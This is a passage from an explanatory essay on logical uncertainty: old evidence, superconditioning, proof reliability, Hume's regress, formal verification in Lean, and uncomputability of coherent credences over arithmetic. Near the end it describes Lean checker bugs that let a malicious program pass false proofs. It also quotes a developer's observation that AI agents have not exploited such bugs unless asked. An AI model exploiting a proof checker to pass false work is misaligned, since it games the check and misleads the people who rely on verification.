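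Howson thinks Garber picks the wrong fact as the one that confirms general relativity. Logicians can code sentences as numbers, which turns "H entails E" into a statement of arithmetic, and it seems bizarre for arithmetic to confirm a theory of gravity. Einstein and other physicists said that Mercury's motion confirmed the theory. According to Howson, the derivation caused the rise in confidence, but causing confidence is different from confirming, since a drug might also make someone more confident in relativity.

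Howson's account measures how plausible a hypothesis H is relative to background information that excludes the evidence E. General relativity entails Mercury's observed motion, and its only rival made that motion extremely unlikely, so the motion strongly favours relativity. This explains well why Mercury's motion is still evidence today, but not how someone who already has both the theory and the data should respond on deriving the data from the theory. Howson grants that Einstein almost certainly did not reason this way. Mercury's motion is also relevant on Garber's account, because the same derivation would have refuted relativity if the perihelion had moved as Newton's theory predicts.

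Glymour discussed the proposal with Garber before *Theory and Evidence* came out, and agreed that what matters is discovering a connection between theory and evidence. But Glymour was interested in what kind of connection it has to be, and considered the discovery's effect on anyone's degrees of belief a side issue.

### Striking out possibilities directly

Conditionalizing on X works only for someone who already understands X. Pettigrew describes a person who has credences in H, E and X but does not yet realise what "entails" means. To learn this, she must rule out only world 3. None of her three sentences is false at world 3 alone, so becoming certain of one of them would not achieve this. Adding a fourth sentence that describes world 3 would not help either, because she would first have to learn how it relates to the other three.

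Pettigrew concludes that a person can learn either by becoming certain of a sentence in which they already have a credence or by ruling out possibilities directly. Carol did the latter when she noticed that one of her three sentences was the disjunction of the others. People can also learn from observation without becoming certain of any sentence that captures what they saw. Jeffrey discussed people who see something in dim light and become more confident about its colour in this way.

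The rule for such cases is superconditioning, an idea that Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, traces to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Suppose an agent is about to learn one of several things, each of which would strike out some of its open worlds, and has a plan for what its credences will be in each case. The plan is a superconditioning plan if we can give the open worlds weights that add up to 1 and meet two conditions:

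1. The agent's present credence in each sentence is the total weight on the worlds where that sentence is true.
2. The planned credences in each case are what we get by deleting the struck-out worlds and scaling up the other weights until they add up to 1 again (unless all the weight was on the struck-out worlds).

This is conditionalization on worlds, but the agent does not need a credence in each world as long as suitable weights exist.

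Pettigrew's example is an agent with credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". The agent understands "or", so it considers four worlds possible. It is about to learn whether A and B are both true. If both are true, it plans to have a credence of 1 in all three sentences. Otherwise, it plans to have credences of 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10, respectively.

| A | B | A or B | Weight now | If both are true | If not both are true |
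|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 2/12 | 1 | out |
| true | false | true | 1/12 | out | 1/10 |
| false | true | true | 6/12 | out | 6/10 |
| false | false | false | 3/12 | out | 3/10 |

The present weights give A 2/12 + 1/12 = 1/4, B 2/12 + 6/12 = 2/3, and "A or B" 2/12 + 1/12 + 6/12 = 3/4, as required. If A and B are not both true, the first row is ruled out, and dividing the other weights by 10/12 gives the last column. A then has 1/10, B has 6/10, and "A or B" has 1/10 + 6/10 = 7/10, as planned. No other weights fit the agent's present credences, so those credences determine the whole plan. For example, the third row must have 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, because it is the only row where "A or B" is true and A is false.

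Huttegger proves that a change of credences can have this form exactly when the present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. Here the weights are 1/6 for learning that A and B are both true and 5/6 for learning that they are not both true. For A, this gives 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4, which is the present credence. The same weights also give the present credences in B and "A or B".

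An agent whose plan fails this test is open to a sure loss. Suppose its credence in A is 0.25 now but will be at least 0.3 whatever it learns. If a bet pays $10 when A is true, the agent should be willing to sell it now for $2.60 and buy it back later for $2.90, which loses $0.30 whether or not A is true. Pettigrew shows that every plan that breaks the superconditioning rule exposes the agent to a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and that another combination of credences and plan is more accurate in every open world.

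The test also distinguishes Einstein's derivation from Howson's drug. In Garber's example the calculation could have come out either way, and the current credence of 0.4 in H is the average of the credences that would follow each result, weighted by the probability of that result (0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.4). A person who knows that a drug will make them more confident in relativity, whatever is true, expects a later credence higher than their current one, so they fail the test. Huttegger takes failure as a sign that a change of credence did not come from learning, though passing does not prove that it did.

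Superconditioning gives Carol less guidance. Many sets of weights fit her original credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 in her three sentences. Some would give her new credences of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.75, and others would give her 0.6 in all three. The rule permits both results, and her old credences give no reason to prefer either. Superconditioning also applies to plans, and a person can hardly plan for an insight that has never occurred to them, though they may still be disposed to respond to it in a certain way.

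### How deduction and observation differ

Pettigrew holds that deduction and observation both shrink the set of open worlds. Someone who uncovers a coin or calculates a digit of pi deletes the worlds that disagree with the result and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This leaves aside the chance of a calculation error.

An agent updates on both kinds of result in the same way, so it can combine them in one calculation. The sealed box described earlier either tosses a coin to choose its colour or flashes red if the googolth digit of pi is odd and green if it is even. Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis about the box a credence of one half, gives each parity one half, and treats the two questions as independent. If the box flashes red, the agent's credence in the pi hypothesis stays at one half, because red had a probability of one half on the coin hypothesis and, given the agent's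 ignorance of the digit, one half on the pi hypothesis. This response seemed sensible earlier but was incompatible with coherence. Seeing the flash also changes the agent's opinion about arithmetic, raising its credence that the digit is odd to three quarters. If the agent could then calculate the digit, it would end up with the same credences as if it had calculated first and looked at the box afterwards.

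Deducing a fact requires no new observations. Garber compared not knowing the least prime above a million with not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. However, a person locked in a room with a pencil can work out the prime but not the number of books. Once Einstein had the equations and the astronomers' figures, he could derive the result by thinking alone.

The result of a correct deduction also could not have been otherwise. The coin could have landed tails, but if the digit is odd, it could not have been even. This makes no difference to the agent before the calculation, because it cannot tell which parity is impossible and has to plan for both. It matters afterwards, because an agent that has seen heads can describe a consistent situation in which the coin landed tails and it saw tails, but an agent that has calculated an odd digit cannot describe one in which it calculated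 correctly and got an even digit.

Finally, an agent usually has more control over when it makes a deduction than when it makes an observation. Astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to measure how the sun bends starlight, another early test of relativity, and clouds could have spoiled the attempt. Einstein could have done the Mercury calculation on any free day after writing down the equations. This is a difference of degree, since people can often choose when to observe something, and a proof may occur to someone who wasn't trying to find one.

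This control over when to prove a theorem can affect whether an observation seems to support a theory. In an example from Eells, a person has a credence of 0.5 in a theory, which would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F and 0.8 given both. Learning E raises their credence from 0.5 to 0.7 if they learn it first, but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 if they already know F. If E is an observation and F is a theorem they could prove at any time, they can make the observation count in the theory's favour by putting off the proof, but their credence will be 0.8 once they have learned both, whatever the order.

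## How certain a proof or a calculation can make its user

An agent that calculates a digit of pi and then rules out every world with a different digit is treating its calculation as infallible. In 1873 William Shanks, an English amateur mathematician, published 707 decimals of pi that he had calculated by hand. The 528th was wrong, and so were most of the later ones, but nobody noticed until D. F. Ferguson recalculated them in the 1940s. Shanks's belief about the 528th decimal was false even though that decimal could not have been any other digit. Similarly, a theorem is necessarily true, but someone who has a correct proof of it may still be uncertain, because they may have good reason to wonder whether the proof is correct.

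### Errors in long proofs

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and each step independently has a 0.999 probability of being sound. The probability that the whole proof is sound is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. With 5,000 steps, it is less than 0.01.

When each step of a 1,000-step proof is sound with probability 0.999, the probability that the whole proof is sound depends heavily on whether errors in different steps are independent. If the steps were all sound or all unsound together, it would be 0.999. If every such proof contained exactly one error, equally likely to be at any step, it would be 0.

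A theorem can be true even if its proof is flawed. If the proof has a 37% chance of being free of errors, and the theorem would still have a 90% chance of being true if the proof contained one, the author's credence in the theorem should be 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.9, or about 0.94.

If someone with a 90% chance of spotting any given error checks the proof and finds nothing, the chance that a given step is unsound falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and the probability that the proof is free of error rises to 0.905. If a second checker, equally good and no more likely to miss what the first one missed, also finds nothing, the probability rises to 0.990. But checkers often share blind spots. For example, they may have learned the same false lemma from the same textbook. The last column of the table shows the results if every checker overlooks the same tenth of possible errors and has a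 90% chance of spotting each of the others.

| Checks that find nothing | Probability of no error, independent checkers | Probability of no error, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.827 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.897 |
| Any larger number | approaches 1 | never exceeds 0.905 |

Error rates are hard to measure because people can count only the errors they have found. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, three had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error.

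### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that "all knowledge degenerates into probability" because people can make mistakes in applying the infallible rules of mathematics. A mathematician grows more confident in a new proof with each rereading, and more confident still when friends and then the learned world approve of it. Hume took this gradual increase to show that the mathematician's confidence was always a matter of probability. Merchants likewise lay out their accounts in a way that exposes mistakes, rather than relying on their accountants' skill alone.

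Hume extended the point to the simplest sums. He argued that a long addition is a series of small ones, so if each small addition were certain, the total would be too. Since nobody is certain of the total of a long account, the small additions can't all be certain. This inference is sound up to a point, but a person may be entirely certain that 1 + 1 = 2 and still doubt that they carried every digit correctly.

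In the second, more ambitious half of the argument, Hume says that once we have estimated how reliable we are at arithmetic, we should ask how reliable we are at making such estimates, then how reliable that second judgment is, and so on without end. He thought each new doubt must weaken the original belief, until nothing remained of it.

Many readers have taken Hume to be multiplying probabilities. If A is the claim that the first thousand whole numbers add up to 500,500, B is the claim that A is probably true, and C is the claim that B is probably true, then multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives a number that shrinks towards zero. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, point out that this leaves out half the calculation, because A may be true even if B is false:

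cr(A) = cr(A given B) × cr(B) + cr(A given not-B) × cr(not-B).

In one example, each claim in a chain A, B, C, and so on has probability 0.9 if the next claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Someone certain of B has a credence of 0.9 in A. If they come to doubt B but are certain of C, their credence in B is 0.9, and their credence in A falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. If they doubt C as well but are certain of D, their credence in A falls to 0.844. Each drop is 0.4 times the one before, so the credence approaches 5/6 as the doubts continue along the chain. With other numbers, further doubts can raise the credence.

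Hume's own scale complicates this reply. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, notes that zero on that scale means indifference, which is one half on the modern scale. Suppose each claim has probability 0.9 if the next is true and only 0.1 if it is false. The successive credences in A are then 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on, approaching one half. On Hume's scale they are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, the shrinking product Hume seems to have had in mind. But this assumes that a person who has misjudged their own reliability probably has the wrong answer, and people who overestimate their skill at addition are usually still fairly good at it.

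Millican's main objection is that nothing obliges us to keep questioning our own reliability. Suppose someone has solved a quadratic equation, will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong, and has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past. They should pay up to $50 for insurance against a mistake, so it is worth thinking about their reliability. Asking how accurate that reliability estimate is makes sense only if they have new information, such as a record of how well they have estimated their reliability before. Even then, the record would probably change what they should pay for insurance, not their answer to the equation. Without such information, a further doubt gives them no more reason to lower their credence than to raise it.

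Hume did not expect anyone to give up all their beliefs, because he thought that nature compels us to form judgments and that the mind cannot sustain such strained reasoning for long. The argument does not appear in his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects that Hume had found its flaw when he tried to apply it to examples.

### Coherence for a fallible reasoner

The regress fails, but Hume's starting point is enough to cause trouble for coherence. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology*, presents the trouble as a dilemma. Suppose an agent has correctly proved a theorem T:

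1. Coherence requires the agent to have credence 1 in T.
2. The agent may have good evidence that its reasoning is unreliable. Perhaps a trustworthy friend tells it that its coffee contained a drug that makes people reason badly without noticing.
3. An agent that respects this evidence will have a credence below 1 in T.

The agent must therefore either be incoherent or ignore its evidence. Even a flawless reasoner can face this choice, as in Skipper's argument against logical omniscience. A coherent agent also can't stay certain of T while planning to be less sure if it learns that it took the drug, because an agent with credence 1 in T also has credence 1 in T given any claim it considers possible, including the claim that it was drugged when it wrote the proof.

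Suppose an agent has written a proof of a theorem T but thinks there is a 5% chance that it made a mistake, and that half of all proofs with mistakes have false conclusions. A credence of 0.975 in T looks sensible, but any credence below 1 in a theorem exposes the agent to a Dutch book. Christensen concludes that the ideals of rationality may conflict, so a rational agent sometimes has to violate one of them.

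Pettigrew's Personal Probabilism avoids the conflict if worlds in which T is false are still open to the agent. But in Pettigrew's account, reasoning either rules a world out or leaves it open, and a fallible reasoner needs something in between. One way to provide this is to have the agent conditionalize on the fact that its calculation gave a certain answer. If the agent has credence 0.5 that a digit is odd, and its calculations are right 99% of the time, then getting the answer "odd" should raise that credence to 0.99. Neither parity is ruled out, and the plan passes the superconditioning test because the agent's possible new credences in "odd", 0.99 and 0.01, average to 0.5.

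An agent that learns in this way treats its own reasoning as it would a pocket calculator with a known error rate. It still has to rely on the arithmetic of the update itself. It could treat that arithmetic as fallible too, but Millican's example suggests there is little point unless it knows something about how often such updates go wrong.

### The four-colour theorem

Logical knowledge comes from proving or calculating, and observational knowledge comes from looking at something, including a calculator's display. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken made this distinction hard to apply in 1976, when they used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour.

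To prove the four-colour theorem, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer then verified that any map containing it could be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the smallest. The computer needed more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat all its work by hand.

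The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem made mathematics partly empirical. A mathematician can survey an ordinary proof, meaning read it through and see that the conclusion follows, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. Belief in the theorem therefore rested on a kind of experiment, running the program, and on evidence that the machine and program were reliable. Tymoczko compared this to a community of mathematicians who accept results because a brilliant colleague, Simon, reports having verified them.

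Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make knowledge empirical. Someone reading a proof in a book has to see the page, but their eyesight only gives them access to the argument and doesn't justify its conclusion. Burge holds that we may accept an intelligible message from an apparently rational source without first collecting evidence about the source, unless we have a particular reason for doubt. A computer can be such a source because its working depends on its designers' reasoning.

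Burge's reply is most convincing when the reader has no reason to suspect a fault. But programs often have bugs, and a person who knows this needs some evidence, usually from testing, that the bugs do not affect the result. Tymoczko's contrast with ordinary proof is also less sharp than it looks, because Shanks relied on paper records and memory, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not read. Whether or not we call the resulting knowledge empirical, the user's credence should depend on how likely the whole process was to give a wrong answer.

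Human referees can be less certain than a program's users. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack equal spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said it was 99% sure that the proof was right, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales then organised a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step down to the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that this took about 20 years of human labour, and also lists the four-colour theorem among the results that now have formal proofs.

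### Tests that can give the wrong answer

The four-colour program was supposed to give a definite verdict. Other programs use methods that can fail even when they run perfectly. The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers is the best-known example. To test an odd number n, we first halve n − 1 until we reach an odd number d. Each round then has three steps:

1. Choose a number a at random between 1 and n − 1.
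2. Divide a^d by n and note the remainder. Keep squaring the remainder and reducing it in the same way, up to but not including the power a^(n−1).
3. If the first remainder is 1, or any of them is n − 1, then n passes the round. Otherwise n is certainly composite (not prime).

For n = 9, halving 8 until the result is odd gives d = 1. With a = 2, dividing 2, 2^2 and 2^4 by 9 leaves remainders 2, 4 and 7. The first is not 1 and none is 8, so 9 is composite. A prime always passes, because when n is prime, a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. A composite number passes for at most a quarter of the choices of a, so its chance of passing k independent rounds is at most 1 in 4^k, which is less than one in a million when k is 10.

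That is the probability of passing given that n is composite, and not the probability that n is composite given that it passed. To get the second from the first, we need a credence that n is prime before the test. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, mentions the prime number theorem as one source of such credences. By this theorem, about one in 1,150 odd numbers with roughly 1,000 digits is prime. Suppose we pick one at random and it passes five rounds. A composite number had at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. But composites were about 1,150 times as common to begin with, so this bound guarantees a credence of only about 0.47 that the number is prime. After ten rounds the guaranteed figure is about 0.999. (The true figures are higher, because most composites fail far more often than the bound requires.)

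The test's randomness comes from the choice of a. The credence before the test reflects ignorance of arithmetic, and a coherent agent would not have that ignorance.

Mathematicians use such tests but do not accept them as proofs. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason for this. A hundred rounds leave a smaller chance of error than many long proofs that mathematicians do accept. Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that ordinary proofs are transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by going through the steps, without trusting the author. A list of 100 values of a for which n passed is not transferable, because the reader can confirm each pass but can't tell from the list whether the author chose the values at random. A dishonest author could have tried several hundred values and listed only those for which n passed.

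Fallis answered in 2011 that transferability's benefits to mathematicians as a group do not explain why they completely reject probabilistic proofs. A reader who distrusts the list of random numbers can also run the test again with new ones. That seems a good answer as far as confidence in the result goes, but the reader is then convinced by a new experiment and not by anything the author wrote. Easwaran has identified a real difference between the two kinds of evidence, but it doesn't imply that the credence after a hundred rounds should be lower.

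### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed, equals zero at each negative even number. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge described it as a complete argument presented "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". So even Alpöge relies partly on the computer check, and almost everyone else relies on reports that other people's computers accepted the proof.

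A check of this kind is only as good as the statement being checked. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n is not c^n. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0. There was less room for such a slip with the Riemann hypothesis, because Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported on a formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, well before the proof existed. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code compiles, that two independent tools match its conclusion to Mathlib's statement, and that several proof checkers accept it.

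Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. If the checkers work, the check establishes that the hypothesis follows from those axioms, but it does not explain why the hypothesis is true.

A second proof checker, like a second referee, can catch errors that the first misses, but both can still accept the same false proof. The Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement past Lean's own checker. A second checker, nanoda, did not have that bug. But Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, combined it with an unrelated bug in nanoda to produce a false proof that both checkers accepted. If each checker independently accepted one false proof in 1,000 by accident, both would accept only one in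 a million, but that calculation doesn't apply when someone is looking for a false proof that both will accept.

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded by building a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, users still have to trust that a version of set theory is consistent, that Lean's ordinary checker verified the proof correctly, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program didn't introduce bugs. Translating con-leche into another programming language, with a different compiler, reduces the risk from compiler bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. Con-leche and nanoda both accepted the Riemann proof after the developers had fixed the July bugs.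 Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks, put the chance of a problem at about zero, according to Xataka.

Before November, the main numerical evidence was computed zeros. Riemann approximated at least three (Hiary, Ireland and Kyi, 2024, *A Method for Verifying the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), and in 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that more than 12 trillion zeros lie on the line. Their calculation was also done by computer, but it settled the question only for the zeros it covered.

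The strength of such evidence depends on how common exceptions would be if there were any. MacFie notes that if any map needed five colours, almost all sufficiently large maps would, so finding none among randomly chosen large maps would have been strong evidence for the four-colour theorem. Kurt Gödel gave a similar example, the claim that for each n there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and n²th digits of pi. An exception at n = 3 would need five zeros in a row, and one at n = 4 would need eleven, so if we treat the digits as random, checking the first few cases leaves little doubt. By contrast, exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis could be rare and very far out. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture, a related claim about whole numbers that had held in every case anyone had tested.

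Someone in 2025 could therefore have trusted every calculation of zeros completely and still doubted the Riemann hypothesis. Computing another trillion zeros would have done little to reduce that doubt. The proof covers every zero, so anyone who doubts the hypothesis now has to doubt the axioms, the formal statement, the checkers or the people who ran them. They can reduce most of these doubts by downloading the proof and running their own checker.

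## Why coherent probabilities over arithmetic cannot be computed

Computing the zeros did not provide a rule for turning them into a credence in the Riemann hypothesis. An ambitious remedy would be a program that takes any sentence of arithmetic and returns a probability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted something similar for all of science. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) explains that he asked for a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and for probabilities that a learning machine could actually use.

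Take Peano's axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and assume that they are consistent. Call a sentence a theorem if the axioms prove it, refutable if they prove its negation, and undecided if they do neither. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that some sentences are undecided. We might then want four things from a set of credences:

1. Coherence: the credences obey the probability axioms.
2. Certainty of theorems: every theorem has credence 1.
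3. Openness: every undecided sentence has a credence strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Computability: given a sentence and a margin of error, some program always stops and prints the credence to within that margin.

No set of credences has all four. In fact, the first, second and fourth already conflict.

### A program that sorts sentences

Suppose some program computes coherent credences that are certain of every theorem.

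1. If a sentence is refutable, its negation is a theorem and has credence 1. By coherence, the sentence itself has credence 0.
2. We can therefore write a sorting program. It computes a sentence's credence to within 0.1, then answers "yes" if the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. It always stops, answering "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence.
3. Now write a program Q that has access to its own text, which a standard programming trick allows. Q asks the sorting program about the sentence "Q prints 1". If the answer is "yes", Q prints 0. If it is "no", Q prints 1.
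4. Peano's axioms are strong enough to verify, step by step, any run of a program that stops. So if the answer was "yes", the axioms prove that Q prints 0, which makes "Q prints 1" refutable, and the answer should have been "no". If the answer was "no", "Q prints 1" is a theorem, and the answer should have been "yes".

The sorting program therefore cannot exist, and neither can the program that computes the credences. The argument against a program that decides every sentence of arithmetic was similar, but this result is stronger because the sorting program is allowed to give any answer on undecided sentences.

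Letting an agent be less than certain of theorems doesn't help much. Suppose only that its credences in each sentence and its negation add up to 1. If every theorem had a credence of at least 0.6, every refutable sentence would have at most 0.4, and a program that computed the credences could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do that, so any computable credences of this kind give some theorem a credence below 0.6.

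Coherent probabilities over arithmetic cannot be computed because, for some sentences, no one can say in advance how long to search for a proof. Distant digits of pi don't cause this problem, since a program could eventually calculate each one.

### Being certain of every instance

In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman developed a theory of probabilities for sentences containing "all" and "some". As we add more instances to the conjunction "0 has the property, and 1 has it, and 2 has it", the credence in it can only stay the same or fall. Gaifman's condition on general claims is that the credence in "every number has the property" equals the limit of these credences.

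Coherence doesn't guarantee this condition. Some possible worlds satisfy all of Peano's axioms and contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. A general claim may fail for one of the extras while holding for every ordinary number. A coherent agent can give such worlds some probability, and so doubt a general claim while being certain of each instance.

Gaifman's condition removes that doubt and all other uncertainty about arithmetic. Take Gödel's claim that for each n there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and n²th digits of pi (starting from n = 2). A finite calculation settles each instance. If the claim is true, every finite conjunction of its instances is a theorem and has credence 1, so the general claim must too. If the claim is false, it is refutable and has credence 0. Mercier and colleagues extend this reasoning to sentences with any number of "every"s and "some"s, one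 layer at a time. The agent therefore has credence 1 in every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 in every false one, including those no one could prove or refute.

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to build a sentence L that amounts to "L is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. So if an agent has credence 1 in exactly the true sentences, no formula can define its credences. This is a stronger result than uncomputability, because every computable set of numbers has a defining formula, and so do many sets that no program can compute.

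Mercier and colleagues find the same result for two other natural requirements. One is that the agent be certain of every arithmetical truth. Gaifman and Marc Snir adopted this requirement in 1982 because they wanted arithmetic as a fixed background for empirical claims. They saw the consequence and proposed calling a set of credences definable if a formula gives its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white". Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain almost no arithmetic, so the proposal defeats the purpose of having a rich language.

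The other requirement is that every world the agent considers contain only the ordinary numbers. All such worlds agree about arithmetic, so the agent is again certain of every arithmetical truth. Mercier and colleagues also argue that this requirement implies Gaifman's condition, but that step works only if the weights on worlds add up over infinite collections as well as finite ones. Otherwise an agent could be sure that some ticket will win an infinite lottery while giving credence 0 to the winner being in each finite batch of tickets.

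### Credences that a program can only approach

As a repair, Mercier and colleagues propose dropping Gaifman's condition and demanding certainty only of what the axioms prove. We can then build a set of credences by going through all the sentences in order. We add each sentence to a list unless it contradicts the axioms and the sentences already listed, in which case we add its negation. We give every sentence on the list credence 1 and all others 0.

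No program can tell for sure whether a sentence contradicts the list, but a program can guess by assuming there is no contradiction until it finds one, then correcting the list from that point on. For each sentence, the guesses eventually stop changing. Credences of this kind are limit-computable, meaning that a program can print guesses that approach the right value, but we can never tell how close the latest guess is.

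An agent with a single list is certain about everything, so conditionalization never changes its credences. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several lists that start from different empirical assumptions. If the agent gives two lists weights of 0.3 and 0.7, a sentence that appears only on the first list has credence 0.3.

They also prove that nothing better than limit-computability is possible. For example, no program can approach every credence from below, reporting "no less than 0.3" and later "no less than 0.4". Such a program would also approach the credence in the negation from below, and since the two credences add up to 1, that would give an upper limit on the first. The program could then wait until the lower and upper limits were close together, which would make the credences computable, and they are not.

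Mercier and colleagues consider limit-computable credences useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates improve, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for these credences.

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski 2012) had already described a more open-minded set of credences. They are defined by a process that draws sentences at random, forever, from a distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero probability. The process keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms together with the sentences already kept, and discards the rest. An agent's credence in a sentence is the probability that the process ever keeps it.

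Each finished list is complete and consistent, so these credences are coherent. The process eventually draws every theorem and never rejects one, so theorems have credence 1. The first sentence drawn could be a given undecided sentence or its negation, so an undecided sentence has credence strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if each draw has a 3% chance of producing a particular undecided sentence and a 1% chance of producing its negation, and no other sentence affects which of the two is accepted, the sentence has credence 3/4.

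Demski's credences therefore have the first three properties on the list. They lack the fourth because the process has to check for consistency, but Demski showed that a program can approximate them in the limit. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes a later variant that draws programs instead of sentences. One program can print infinitely many sentences, so the variant can give positive probability to a whole theory such as Peano arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms.

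### Learning general claims from instances

Suppose Gödel's claim about pi is true but undecided. Its negation then has some chance of being drawn first, so an agent with Demski's credences might give the claim a credence of 0.8. Every instance of the claim is a theorem and already has credence 1, so checking instances, even all of them, would never raise the agent's credence in the claim above 0.8.

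Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) wanted agents to be able to learn general claims, and the credences in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* satisfy Gaifman's condition, which makes this possible. Suppose a general claim has credence 0.2. Under the condition, the credence that its first n instances are all true falls towards 0.2 as n grows. After seeing n instances, the agent's credence in the claim is 0.2 divided by the credence in those instances, which approaches 1. If the credence in the instances had levelled off at 0.4 instead, seeing them could never have made the agent more than 50% confident in the claim.

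Credences that satisfy Gaifman's condition cannot be positive for every sentence that is true in some possible world, because the negation of a true but undecided general claim is true in some world with extra numbers. Hutter and colleagues therefore use a weaker form of openness, which requires positive credence only for sentences that are true in some world where, roughly, everything that makes a difference has a name. They prove that some credences satisfy both this requirement and Gaifman's condition.

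*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) reports that this coherent distribution over arithmetic has no computable approximation, even in the limit. Will Sawin and Demski proved this in 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) describes the result as a conflict between learning true general claims from their instances and giving reasonable credence to some slightly more complicated truths.

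We can see the conflict by supposing that a program prints guesses at an agent's credences, and that the guesses have limits with these properties:

- The credence in a true general claim approaches 1 if a finite calculation can check each instance.
- The credences in two incompatible sentences add up to at most 1.
- No true sentence has a limiting credence of 0.

Let q be a program that can read its own text. Given a positive whole number k, q looks through the guesses for the sentence "q stops on every input", starting with the kth guess, and stops when it finds one below 1/k.

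If these guesses approach 0, q finds a low enough guess for every k, so "q stops on every input" is true but has a limiting credence of 0, which the third property forbids. If the guesses approach a positive number, then for some large enough k, no guess from the kth onwards is below 1/k, and q runs forever on input k. "q never stops on input k" is then a true general claim, since q has not stopped after any number of steps. Its credence must approach 1, so the credence in "q stops on every input" must approach 0, which contradicts the assumption that it approaches a positive number.

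Demski's credences avoid this result because they lack the first property. Hutter and colleagues keep it and lose even limit-computability.

In *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, Gaifman (2004) gives an agent credences in a limited set of sentences rather than in the whole language at once. The agent has to respect only the logical connections it can find with its limited deductive capacity. If the set is finite, a program can rule out impossible combinations of truth values, as Pettigrew's agent with three sentences did.

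Credences then depend on the context. Suppose A implies B in one easy step, and B implies C in another. An agent considering only A and C may not see the connection, and may assign probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to C. Once someone mentions B, the agent can no longer hold both credences.

### Steering a credence with true theorems

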